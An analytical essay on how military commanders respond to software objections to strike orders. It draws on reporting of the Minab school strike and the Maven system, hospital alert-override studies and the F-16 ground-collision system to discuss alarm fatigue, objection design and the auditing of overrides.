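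## What commanders are likely to do with frequent machine objections

The closest real case to a commander overriding a machine veto is the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead.

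### How the school became a target

The school had once been part of the base. Straight Arrow News describes satellite images showing a single compound in 2013 and, by 2016, a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

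The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Going by the other dates, an image from 2019 should have shown the fence and the pitch, so either the images were older than that or nobody recognised what was in them. If nobody recognised it, a newer image might not have helped much.

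In the last days before the war, analysts had to update records on thousands of sites. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which summarises a CNN report of 7 July, says they began with mobile missile sites and aircraft, the most immediate threats to American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority. When the bombing began, the intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old.

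Aydogan (2026), another summary of the CNN story, reports that the military's target-development platform had built-in warnings about this. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders set the warnings aside and approved the strikes. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. A Bulgarian account of the same story, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site before it joined the strike list. If that is right, the arrangement worked much like a soft veto, since the system issued a warning and a sufficiently senior officer could go ahead anyway.

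### The software that raised no objection

A second system misled people by raising no objection. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data to help the military choose targets and direct operations. Staff entered the outdated record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare target lists, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

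Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

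Detection theory shows how much damage this expectation could do. In the earlier example, an officer needed evidence about twice as common among bad orders as among sound ones to stop a strike. When the original veto stayed silent, he needed evidence 19 times as common. But if the software isn't checking, its silence is no evidence that the order is sound, and he still needs only the twice-as-common evidence. An officer who wrongly believes the software is checking will therefore dismiss evidence that should have stopped him.

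Bloomberg and CNN relied on different unnamed sources, and their accounts don't show whether the people who trusted Maven also knew about the database warnings when the list was approved. Anyone who knew about the warnings had little reason to treat the lack of an objection from Maven as clearance.

### What remains unknown

The database warnings concerned only the age of a record, not whether the target was correct or a strike would be lawful. The officers who overrode them were therefore not dismissing a warning about a school. A machine veto could have given them that warning if it had connected the analyst's note to the target record.

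The unnamed sources may also have reasons to shift the blame. An intelligence analyst might prefer to blame impatient commanders, and a commander might prefer to blame bad data or overrated software. The reporting also does not show that software decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

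The Pentagon's own report could settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The causes of the strike were still officially unexplained on 22 November, according to a summary of an Atlantic article in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

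### Alarm fatigue or pressure for targets

The commanders may have ignored the warnings because they had seen too many of them (alarm fatigue) or because their superiors wanted a long list of targets quickly (production pressure). These problems need different remedies. Fewer and better warnings should reduce alarm fatigue, but a commander ordered to deliver 1,000 targets by Saturday may override even an excellent warning.

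The account from CNN's sources sounds more like production pressure. Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed officers for targets before the war, and American forces then hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The analysts had also started updating the old data, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had stopped noticing the warnings. They ran out of time and chose what to check first, much as nurses in the Dutch newborn unit chose which alarms to answer.

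Their order of priority was reasonable for protecting American forces but risky for civilians. Old coordinates for a missile launcher are obviously useless because it can move overnight. An outdated record of a building is easier to miss because the building stays in place even when its use changes, as with the supposed weapons factory in Tabqa whose own file showed that it had once been a bakery.

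Fatigue could still have played a part. If records in these databases had carried warnings for years, officers may have stopped paying attention to them. None of the published accounts describes how commanders treated the same warnings in quieter times, and that comparison would best distinguish the two explanations.

Knowing the share of records that carried a warning would also help, but the accounts don't include it. Straight Arrow News writes that the systems flagged "some" records, while IBTimes UK writes that the databases indicated that intelligence on Iranian targets needed updating before use, which sounds more like a general notice.

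Suppose the list has 1,000 targets, 5 of them bad, and that all 5 carry a warning. The remaining figures are also invented:

| Records with a warning | Chance that a flagged target is bad | Time for 30 analysts to recheck them, at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10 | Under 2 hours |
| 900 | 1 in 180 | 30 hours |

If only 50 records carried a warning, the analysts could have rechecked them in a morning, and the commanders' haste would be very hard to excuse. If 900 did, a target with a warning would be only slightly more likely to be bad than the average of 1 in 200 for the whole list. Commanders would then have had to delay the attack, shorten the list or accept the risk. A high share of warnings would make both explanations more plausible, because people grow used to constant warnings and nobody can recheck 900 records overnight.

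If the commanders waived all the warnings in a single decision, rather than overriding them one at a time, they did something closer to bypassing a safety trip in a refinery than to dismissing an alert. Overriding becomes a habit through repetition, so a single decision would be poor evidence of override normalization.

Even under great pressure, the commanders could have left one building for later. Officials told Bloomberg the opening attack was meant to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a reason to strike many targets at once. But the school site was fixed, and surveillance from December 2025 had shown dozens of people in its courtyard. Delaying that strike by a day so somebody could check a recent image would probably have had very little downside.

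### Checks added after the strike

Palantir later gave Maven functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use, and the military has added more public data and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

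These changes bring Maven much closer to a machine veto, but the reports don't specify whether a flag blocks a strike or only appears on a screen, and they give no hit rate or false-alarm rate. "Some anomalies" could mean three real errors among ten flags or three among ten thousand, and commanders would have good reason to treat those systems differently.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If nobody else corrects a wrong entry, Maven may flag it again each time someone proposes the target. The New York clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, so repeated flags about an uncorrected entry could make commanders less likely to heed an otherwise useful check.

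### How commanders differ from doctors and plant operators

Most evidence on overrides comes from hospitals and process plants. How well it applies to commanders depends on several differences between the jobs.

| | Commander | Doctor | Plant operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the warning | His own order, often one his superiors want | Her own prescription | Usually a fault in the process, sometimes his own action |
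| Cost of stopping | From almost nothing to soldiers' lives | Usually small, sometimes a dangerous delay | Lost production, though stopping is usually safer |
| Feedback after a wrong override | Slow, absent or misleading | Often visible in the patient | Minutes for an alarm, perhaps years for a bypassed trip |
| People harmed | Mostly civilians on the other side | The patient | Colleagues, and sometimes the operator |
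| Later use of the record | Discipline or a war-crimes inquiry | A lawsuit or hospital review | An accident investigation |

A doctor can usually change a prescription without asking anyone, but a commander who accepts an objection may have to tell a superior that a target has dropped off the list and tell his staff that their work was wrong. According to 72news.ru, the Pentagon reported its progress in the Iran war mostly in numbers, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. An officer judged by that number looks worse each time he accepts an objection, even if nobody's life depends on the strike.

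Commanders would be more willing than doctors to override an objection when troops are under fire, because delay puts the troops at risk, and less willing when a strike can wait. Minab was a planned attack, and the hurry came from the commanders' own side. A veto that is easier to override when a strike is urgent therefore needs some way to distinguish urgency caused by enemy fire from urgency caused by a deadline set at headquarters.

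Commanders lack feedback most of all. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the damage assessment at Minab pointed to American responsibility within a week. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, had not begun by early July. Investigators had also interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings. Other commanders, who were still attacking Iran, could have used them.

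A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because an independent body ought to examine the agencies involved. That may explain why the Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally does the review, did not begin one, but not why commanders who were still choosing targets could not see the lessons. The agency also had a reason to be careful, because a year earlier its assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

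Without feedback, a commander will underestimate how often a veto is right. Suppose he overrides everything and learns the truth about only one in five of the bad strikes that the original veto flagged. He will see fewer than one of about 54 objections proved correct, or less than 2 per cent, although about 8 per cent are. He will learn to trust the veto less than he should, even if he thinks carefully about every case.

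The fact that other people suffer the harm explains less than it seems to about why commanders dismiss warnings. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that soldiers stationed there said commanders had ignored warnings that the port was poorly defended. The Army concluded in its review that it had made every effort to protect them. If the soldiers are right, commanders can dismiss warnings even when their own troops are at risk.

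Who was killed may have made more difference afterwards. By early December the soldiers' families had the Army's heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, while the families in Minab had no official explanation. But the report gives little advice on preventing another such attack, so a finished investigation doesn't guarantee useful feedback.

An override can also become evidence against the person who made it. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A log showing that an officer had gone ahead after software identified the building as a school would make such a case far stronger. A commander who fears this could check more carefully, cancel any strike that draws an objection, or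 try to get rid of the log.

### When overriding is likely to become routine

Commanders will probably override most objections if superiors demand many strikes quickly, the objections are vague, and nobody has time to check them. An objection such as "intelligence older than five years" on a list of 800 buildings would meet all three conditions. Overrides should be less common if the software names a specific fault that an officer can confirm in a minute.

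Minab is the most direct evidence, and the laboratory and hospital studies support parts of the prediction. Bliss's students answered fewer alarms when fewer were true, and the New York clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them in one visit. Manzey's participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data, but not when they were also given an additional task.

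But Minab is a single case, and it became known because it ended in disaster. Commanders may have heeded other warnings that day and dropped other targets, which would not have made the news. The clinicians and students also faced no pressure from superiors who wanted a particular answer. The evidence that people override poor warnings is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much more they do so under pressure from superiors.

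A force could test the prediction by comparing how commanders treat the same type of objection in a quiet month and in the opening days of an offensive. If they override equally often in both, production pressure is not the main cause. If the rate rises in the offensive and stays high after the pace drops, a habit of overriding has probably formed. The whole prediction would fail if commanders in a rushed campaign received hundreds of vague objections that mostly proved wrong, and still had somebody check nearly every one before striking.

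Specific objections might keep the checking manageable even in a rush. The original veto makes about 54 objections per 1,000 orders. At an hour each, seven analysts could check them all in an eight-hour shift. If a warning based only on a record's age covered 800 records, checking them in the same shift would take 100 analysts. A commander could reasonably ask for seven analysts but would probably not get 100.

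### When commanders may defer too much

Commanders may cancel too many sound strikes if cancelling has no consequences for them, an override needs their signature, and the software has a reputation for being right. This is most likely with a planned strike on a minor target, when no troops are waiting for it. Cancelling then removes only one strike from a long list, whereas an officer who overrides a correct objection is on record as responsible.

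There is less evidence that officers would obey the machine's objections. Staff wrongly thought Maven would catch stale data, and participants in some experiments responded to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system. Legal risk also gives officers a reason to obey. But the staff at Central Command trusted software that let a strike proceed, which is what their superiors wanted. That doesn't show they would have trusted software that objected to one.

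Evidence from hospitals gives a reason to doubt that fear of a recorded override would make commanders obey the machine. Doctors can also face lawsuits over a dangerous prescription, and the software records their overrides, yet prescribers in Alabama overrode 98.9 per cent of allergy alerts. Commanders might behave differently because the harm is greater and foreign prosecutors may investigate, but the published accounts of Minab contain no example of a commander who cancelled a sound strike because a machine objected.

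Cancelling every strike that draws an objection would not always be a mistake, either. If the original veto were applied to 13,000 orders, the number of targets hit in the first weeks of the war, and 1 in 200 were bad, commanders who obeyed every objection would stop about 58 bad strikes and about 650 sound ones. If losing a sound strike is a tenth as bad as carrying out a bad one, obeying would do slightly more harm than good. If it is a hundredth as bad, obeying would do far more good than harm. Whether commanders defer too much therefore depends on a judgement about how much the cancelled strikes were worth.

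An exercise could test the prediction. Two groups of officers would receive the same orders and the same objections, some of them deliberately wrong. One group would be told that lawyers will read each override, and the other that nobody will. If, after checking, both groups override the objections to the same share of sound strikes, fear of the record isn't making officers defer. The result would still need confirmation in real operations, because an exercise doesn't put an officer's career at stake in the same way.

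### When a force may remove the veto

Pressure to remove a veto is likely to grow when commanders can count the hours lost to needless objections but not the civilians saved by cancelled strikes. Those civilians are especially hard to count if nobody checks afterward what was in the building. The pressure should be greatest under leaders who treat speed as the measure of success.

The Pentagon's treatment of its human checks fits this prediction. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. The teams mapped where civilians were and worked out less risky ways to strike. About 200 people were once assigned to this work. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority, and that it also lowered the level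 of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

Officials cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews, while not mandatory, had become routine in earlier years. The officials Bloomberg cited could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the war in Iran.

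The 2025 cuts are good evidence that a force will remove checks it considers a burden. They are weaker evidence of how it will respond to false alarms, because they were part of a wider political programme and there is no sign that the teams had raised too many mistaken objections. Software may also be harder to cut than people, because it has no salary to save and a contractor has an interest in keeping it. After Minab, the military expanded Maven's checks. The expansion after Kabul, the cuts in 2025 and the new checks in 2026 suggest a cycle in which a force adds safeguards after a scandal and removes them once it fades.

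Commanders may put little pressure on a force to remove a soft veto that nobody audits, because they can ignore it with almost no consequences. They will probably push mainly against hard vetoes and soft ones whose overrides somebody reads. The pressure may also weaken a veto without removing it. An administrator can raise the threshold until objections almost stop, much as the FAA did with the altitude warnings at Guam, and the force can still truthfully say it has a veto.

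Maven's new checks could test this prediction. It is wrong if the checks are still in use at the same settings after a few years of operations, even though most of their flags have proved needless and reviewers have read the overrides. If the flags become rarer but the databases have not become more accurate, somebody has probably raised the threshold.

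## Designing objections that are heeded and auditing overrides

Before a force switches on a veto, it should work out how many objections its officers can examine. Suppose an officer can spend four hours of a shift on objections, at 12 minutes each, which is enough time for 20. The original veto would give him 54 for every 1,000 orders, so he would have to rush them or leave most of them unexamined.

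### A budget of objections

Engineers can set a threshold to fit such a budget by choosing the highest false-alarm rate that people can handle and then taking the best hit rate available at that rate. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, did this for a car warning system that listens for vehicles hidden behind buildings. At real blind junctions it detected as many vehicles as an earlier acoustic system, with 42 per cent fewer false alarms. That improvement came from better use of the evidence, which setting a budget can't provide. The tests used recordings, so they don't show whether drivers would heed the warnings.

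Keeping the original veto within 20 objections per 1,000 orders requires a higher threshold, which lowers its hit rate to about 78 per cent. About one objection in five is then right, compared with one in twelve before, but the veto misses about one bad order in every 1,000 orders, up from about one in every 2,000.

A fixed limit on objections becomes dangerous when the tempo rises. If the same officer receives 2,000 orders in a shift but still no more than 20 objections, the hit rate falls to about 67 per cent and the number of missed bad orders triples, from about one to about three. A force that reaches the limit should therefore add people or slow the strike list. A force under pressure for targets will probably raise the threshold for objections instead, because that is easier and nobody will notice.

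Removing a few bad rules can prevent many overrides. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

### Warnings that state a probability

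A veto can also show the officer how likely each objection is to be right. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested this idea on people who did a tracking task while judging from four numbers on a screen whether a signal was present. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The paper concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load. The result is only suggestive because just four people took part.

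In a later laboratory experiment, 60 participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that checked its products. For half of them, every alert looked the same. The other half received the same number of alerts, divided into 16 red alarms, of which 14 were correct, and 52 less reliable amber warnings. When participants could not check the alerts, those with the plain alarm acted on about two thirds of them, while those with the graded alarm acted on 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the amber warnings. When participants could check, those with the graded alarm checked nearly all the amber warnings, accepted most of the red alarms immediately, and did better at their other task.

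The original veto's 54 objections could be graded in the same way by adding a second, higher threshold:

| Grade of objection | Objections per 1,000 orders | Bad orders among them | Chance that the objection is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | About 5 | 2.8 | About 1 in 2 |
| Weak | About 49 | 1.7 | About 1 in 28 |

An officer with ten minutes to spare now knows which objections to spend them on. But he may ignore the weak objections altogether, and about a third of all the bad orders receive weak objections.

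Another experiment with the simulated plant suggests that this is likely. Participants couldn't check the alerts, and most of those with three grades of alert ignored the lowest. The best results came from a plain alarm with a high threshold. It missed more faults than the other systems, but people obeyed it so consistently that fewer faults went unaddressed overall. This supports dropping weak objections if nobody can check them, but the case is much weaker for a headquarters with analysts to spare. Faults also occurred in 30 per cent of the experiment's cases, which is probably far more often than bad orders occur.

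A stated probability can also be wrong because it depends on the base rate. The strong objections in the table are right about half the time if 1 order in 200 is bad, but they would be right only 18 per cent of the time if 1 in 1,000 were bad, and 98 per cent if 1 in 5 were. Xu and Sankar could correct their system's risk scores by checking whether a vehicle came round the corner seconds later. A force can't check an objection this way after cancelling a strike, so it should probably show a rough range ("between 1 in 5 and 1 in 2") and revise it as investigators judge more cases.

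### Hard vetoes for listed sites

A hard veto is easiest to defend when it relies on one fact that somebody can quickly confirm or correct. The clearest case is an aim point inside the boundary of a hospital on the no-strike list. The software only has to compare coordinates, and an officer who thinks the entry is wrong can ask whoever maintains the list to change it. This rule would have stopped the strike on the Kunduz hospital if it had been applied to the coordinates the crew sent to Bagram. Proportionality is unsuitable for a hard veto because the software can't check it against a list.

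Even this narrow rule will sometimes stop a lawful strike. The list entry may be out of date, or fighters may be launching attacks from the hospital, which can then lose its legal protection after a warning. The warfarin trial showed that a nearly hard stop can cause dangerous delays even when the software correctly detects what it was built to detect. The keeper of the list therefore has to be on duty whenever strikes are possible.

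Commanders could also get around a hard veto by changing the no-strike list. The American military took a Mosul hospital off its list before bombing it, so a hard veto would not have stopped the strike. Removing a site from the list should require the same controls as bypassing a safety trip in a refinery, including a named approver and an expiry date.

A rule this narrow will also miss most bad orders. It would not have protected the Razzo family in Mosul, whose houses were not on any list.

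### Objections that name the disputed fact

A better objection than "possible civilian presence" would read, "The target file lists this building as a barracks. An image from last month shows a playground. Open both images (one minute)." The officer then knows what is in dispute and can settle it himself.

The best evidence for this design comes from Manzey and colleagues, whose participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the data behind them. The warning must also reach somebody who can act on it. In the Mayo Clinic's records, the most common of the heavily overridden alerts warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99 per cent of the time. Al Wahsh and colleagues' expert panel explained that the alert fired when doctors opened the record before the pharmacists had finished their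 part of the work. An objection about an old satellite image should likewise go first to the analyst who can order a new one.

Naming a fact in each objection also has drawbacks. If the software must always name one, it can't flag an order that looks wrong but can't be tied to a specific fact, so its hit rate will fall. An officer may check the named fact, find that it is correct and stop looking, even though something else is wrong with the order. If a language model writes the objection, it may give a plausible reason that the records don't support, so the objection should link to the record itself.

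### A second check with fresh information

A force can also have analysts double-check every objection before the commander sees it. Suppose they check the 54 objections against new information, such as another drone pass or a phone call to the hospital, and confirm 90 per cent of the correct objections and 10 per cent of the incorrect ones. These rates are assumptions, like those of the original veto.

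Of the 4.5 bad orders that the veto flagged, about 4 remain. Of the 50 sound ones, about 5 remain. The commander sees 9 objections, 45 per cent of them right. The two steps together catch 81 per cent of bad orders (0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of sound ones (0.05 × 0.1). A higher threshold could give the commander the same precision without a second check, but at a much higher price:

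| Design | Objections the commander sees per 1,000 orders | Share that are right | Share of bad orders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original veto | 54 | 8% | 90% |
| Original veto and second check | 9 | 45% | 81% |
| Higher threshold only | 7 | 45% | 60% |

The second check does better than the higher threshold because it adds evidence. It is feasible because analysts review only 54 orders instead of 1,000.

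The check has to be accurate, though. A hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent imply a d′ of about 2.6, nearly as high as the veto's own. With rates of 80 and 20 per cent, precision would be only 27 per cent, and the veto and the check together would catch 72 per cent of the bad orders.

The analysts will also dismiss some correct objections. If commanders act on every objection, and a missed bad order is as harmful as 100 needless objections, the original veto and the two-step design do almost the same total harm, not counting the analysts' time. The two-step design stops more bad orders if commanders act on every objection that survives the second check but would have acted on fewer than 90 per cent of the original veto's correct objections. They probably would have acted on fewer, because the original veto makes eleven wrong objections for each right one.

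All of this fails if both checks rely on the same faulty data. Suppose half of the wrong objections come from errors in a map that the analysts also use, and the analysts repeat every error. The commander then sees about 31 objections, of which only 13 per cent are right. A shared error can also lead analysts to dismiss a correct objection. If software had flagged the school in Minab, an analyst who checked the main targeting database would have found it listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and cleared the strike.

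Xu and Sankar's analysis also assumes that camera and microphone errors are unrelated. They warn that this is only roughly true in heavy rain, which dirties the lens and drowns out the sound. In a related argument, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, writes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a person under extreme time pressure, with "no more information than the system itself possesses", can't reliably correct its decisions. He was writing about people who override AI targeting, but an officer who has only the video that the veto has analysed is in much the same position.

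### The F-16's last-second recovery

Developers of ground-collision systems reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) that fighter pilots quickly learned to "tune out" false ground warnings or switched the system off. The US Air Force eventually responded with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It takes control of the aircraft at the last moment, when a pilot who was going to pull up would already have done so.

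The computer repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. In one training flight, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system recovered the jet. Flight tests that ended in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in an Air Force magazine.

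The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. The developers' paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why avoiding nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft. The ranking makes sense because the system can't recover an aircraft if pilots have switched it off.

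Engineers have turned "do not interfere" into a precise rule. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) explains that a recovery is nuisance-free if it is both timely and aggressive. The aircraft must use the strongest manoeuvre allowed, and its lowest point must just touch a safety buffer above the ground. If the system acts earlier or more gently, the pilot can fairly complain that he still had time to recover the aircraft himself. In the paper's own simulations, a design built on this rule avoided the ground in 849 of 850 dives without a nuisance activation.

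Detection theory explains why waiting works. Ten seconds before impact, a pilot diving at a target and a pilot who has passed out may look the same to the computer. By the last possible moment, a conscious pilot has usually pulled up, so a continued dive is strong evidence that something is wrong. The delay greatly increases d′ and does no harm as long as the aircraft can still recover.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), says on its page *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that it significantly reduced ground collisions in fighters after systems that only warned the pilot had failed to reduce them enough. This doesn't prove that pilots had been ignoring the warnings,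 because an unconscious pilot can't respond to even a reliable one.

Users don't always respond to an automatic veto by removing it. Pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it rarely bothered them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on manoeuvres similar to those they would have chosen, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

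The developers also had to choose between a soft and a hard veto. They first let test pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft. According to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, the developers changed their minds after flight tests showed that even a slight push in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. Lockheed Martin nevertheless lists a pilot override among the features of the F-16 system.

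### Whether strikes have a last moment

Some strikes offer a comparable last moment for a check. The error in the Kunduz strike arose in the aircraft, so only a late check could have found it.

A late check could also treat the commander's inaction as evidence. If a crew is about to fire on a listed hospital and nobody has called off the attack, the people involved probably don't know it is a hospital. But a commander who knows and has a lawful reason to attack would look the same to the software. A force could separate the two cases by making commanders record such decisions and their reasons in advance. The software would then object only if it found no record.

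Waiting would not have helped in Minab, because the target record was already wrong a week before the launch and would have stayed wrong until somebody looked at a newer image. The map in an F-16 is more dependable because mountains change much less than buildings, which can be turned into schools.

Abandoning a strike may also leave troops under fire, whereas a pilot who climbs away from the ground loses only a few seconds. And a commander who has knowingly ordered an unlawful strike doesn't want to be stopped, unlike a pilot about to crash.

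The last moment may also come too early to be useful. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, notes that the F-16's manoeuvre doesn't suit transport aircraft or bombers, which climb less well. They generally have to begin a recovery sooner, when it is less clear that the pilot has made a mistake. Strikes with weapons that can't be recalled have the same problem. For a cruise missile without a recall link, the last moment is launch, which could be an hour before impact, and people might enter the target building during that hour.

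Under its "do no harm" rule, Auto GCAS switches itself off if it can't verify its own sensor data, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*. Copying this feature unchanged in a strike veto would be harmful. If the veto went silent whenever a record was too old to trust, it would give no warning about the targets that most needed checking. Officers might then take the silence as clearance, as some staff apparently did with Maven. The screen should show clearly that the software could not check the target.

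Late automatic stops are best kept for simple facts that rarely change, such as the position of a listed hospital. An objection that somebody has to investigate should come as early as possible, while there is still time to send a drone to look.

### What an override rate can show

Once a veto is in use, the force has to find out whether officers are considering its objections. A high override rate is very weak evidence that they aren't, because an officer who judged every one of the original veto's objections correctly would still override about 92 per cent of them.

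Even an officer who has overridden every objection may have done nothing wrong. The chance that a perfect judge overrides all of n objections is

(1 − precision)ⁿ

If about 8 per cent of objections are valid, a person who judges 10 objections without error has a 42 per cent chance of overriding all of them. The chance drops below 5 per cent only after about 35 objections. Even then, about 5 in 100 perfect judges will have overridden every objection, so such a record justifies a closer look but not punishment.

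Higher precision reduces the number of objections the auditor needs. If a second check has raised precision to 45 per cent, six overrides in a row are suspicious. But the auditor doesn't get an answer any sooner, because the officer has to handle about 650 orders to receive enough objections, with or without the second check. If only 1 order in 1,000 is bad, the original veto's precision is about 2 per cent, and the auditor needs nearly 170 objections, or about 3,300 orders.

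### Reviewing the overrides themselves

Independent reviewers can find out directly whether officers overrode correct objections. They take a sample of objections and, without being told what the officer decided, judge whether each was correct from the best information available, including any that the officer lacked. They then judge separately whether he acted reasonably on what he had, because a careful officer can still be wrong.

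Grading objections by strength means such a review can examine far fewer overrides. About half of the strong objections are right. If an officer overrides all of them, reviewers who examine five have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that he should have heeded. They would need to examine about 40 ungraded overrides for the same chance. Reviewers should still examine some overrides of weak objections, or officers will learn that nobody checks those.

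For planned strikes, reviewers can read the sample before the attack, in time to stop a mistake. They should also examine some of the strikes that officers cancelled, so that officers can't avoid scrutiny by cancelling.

The log can also show whether an officer looked at anything. If he is supposed to compare two images and overrides the objection after four seconds without opening either, he almost certainly didn't compare them. Time alone is a weaker measure, because he could leave the window open without looking at it. A fast override can also be justified if he checked the target an hour earlier, much as air traffic controllers had often acted before their alerts sounded.

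Repeated stock reasons are another warning sign. An officer who enters "target confirmed" for fifty objections has probably stopped considering them. But if all fifty concern the same wrong entry in a database, the repeated reason may be accurate, and the force should correct the entry and leave the officer alone.

None of these measures explains why people override. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. A technical group found no fault in the software and no change to it. Staff interviews pointed to several causes, including the recent end of the clinic's universal mask requirement. Al Wahsh and colleagues note that the executives' dashboards could show the trend but not the reason for it. A similar jump in a strike headquarters might follow a new rule on who can approve targets, and auditors would have to ask the officers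 why.

### Planted test orders

Airport security services test their screeners during ordinary shifts. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener must report it. The software then displays a message that the image was a test. Because the operators know the right answer, they can measure how often each screener misses a threat without waiting for a real one.

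A force could test officers in the same way by planting bad orders that the veto is sure to flag. Ten planted orders give only a rough measure, because an officer who heeds all ten objections could still be ignoring up to about 26 per cent of such objections, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. He would have to heed about 30 in a row to bring that limit down to 10 per cent.

Planted orders may also keep officers alert. If the force adds 10 planted orders to every 1,000 real ones, the share of objections that are right rises from 8 to about 23 per cent. A similar remedy was the only one that worked in Wolfe's experiments on rare targets, but it also led to more false reports. Here, that would mean cancelling more sound strikes.

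Planting test orders is far more dangerous than showing airport screeners images of bombs, because an officer who overrides the objection to a planted order could cause a real aircraft to attack a real hospital. The system that releases weapons should require positive proof that an order is real, which planted orders never receive. Labelling the order as a test isn't enough, because a software fault could remove the label before the order reaches the weapon. Even if the system requires proof, an officer might telephone the crew and tell them to go ahead.

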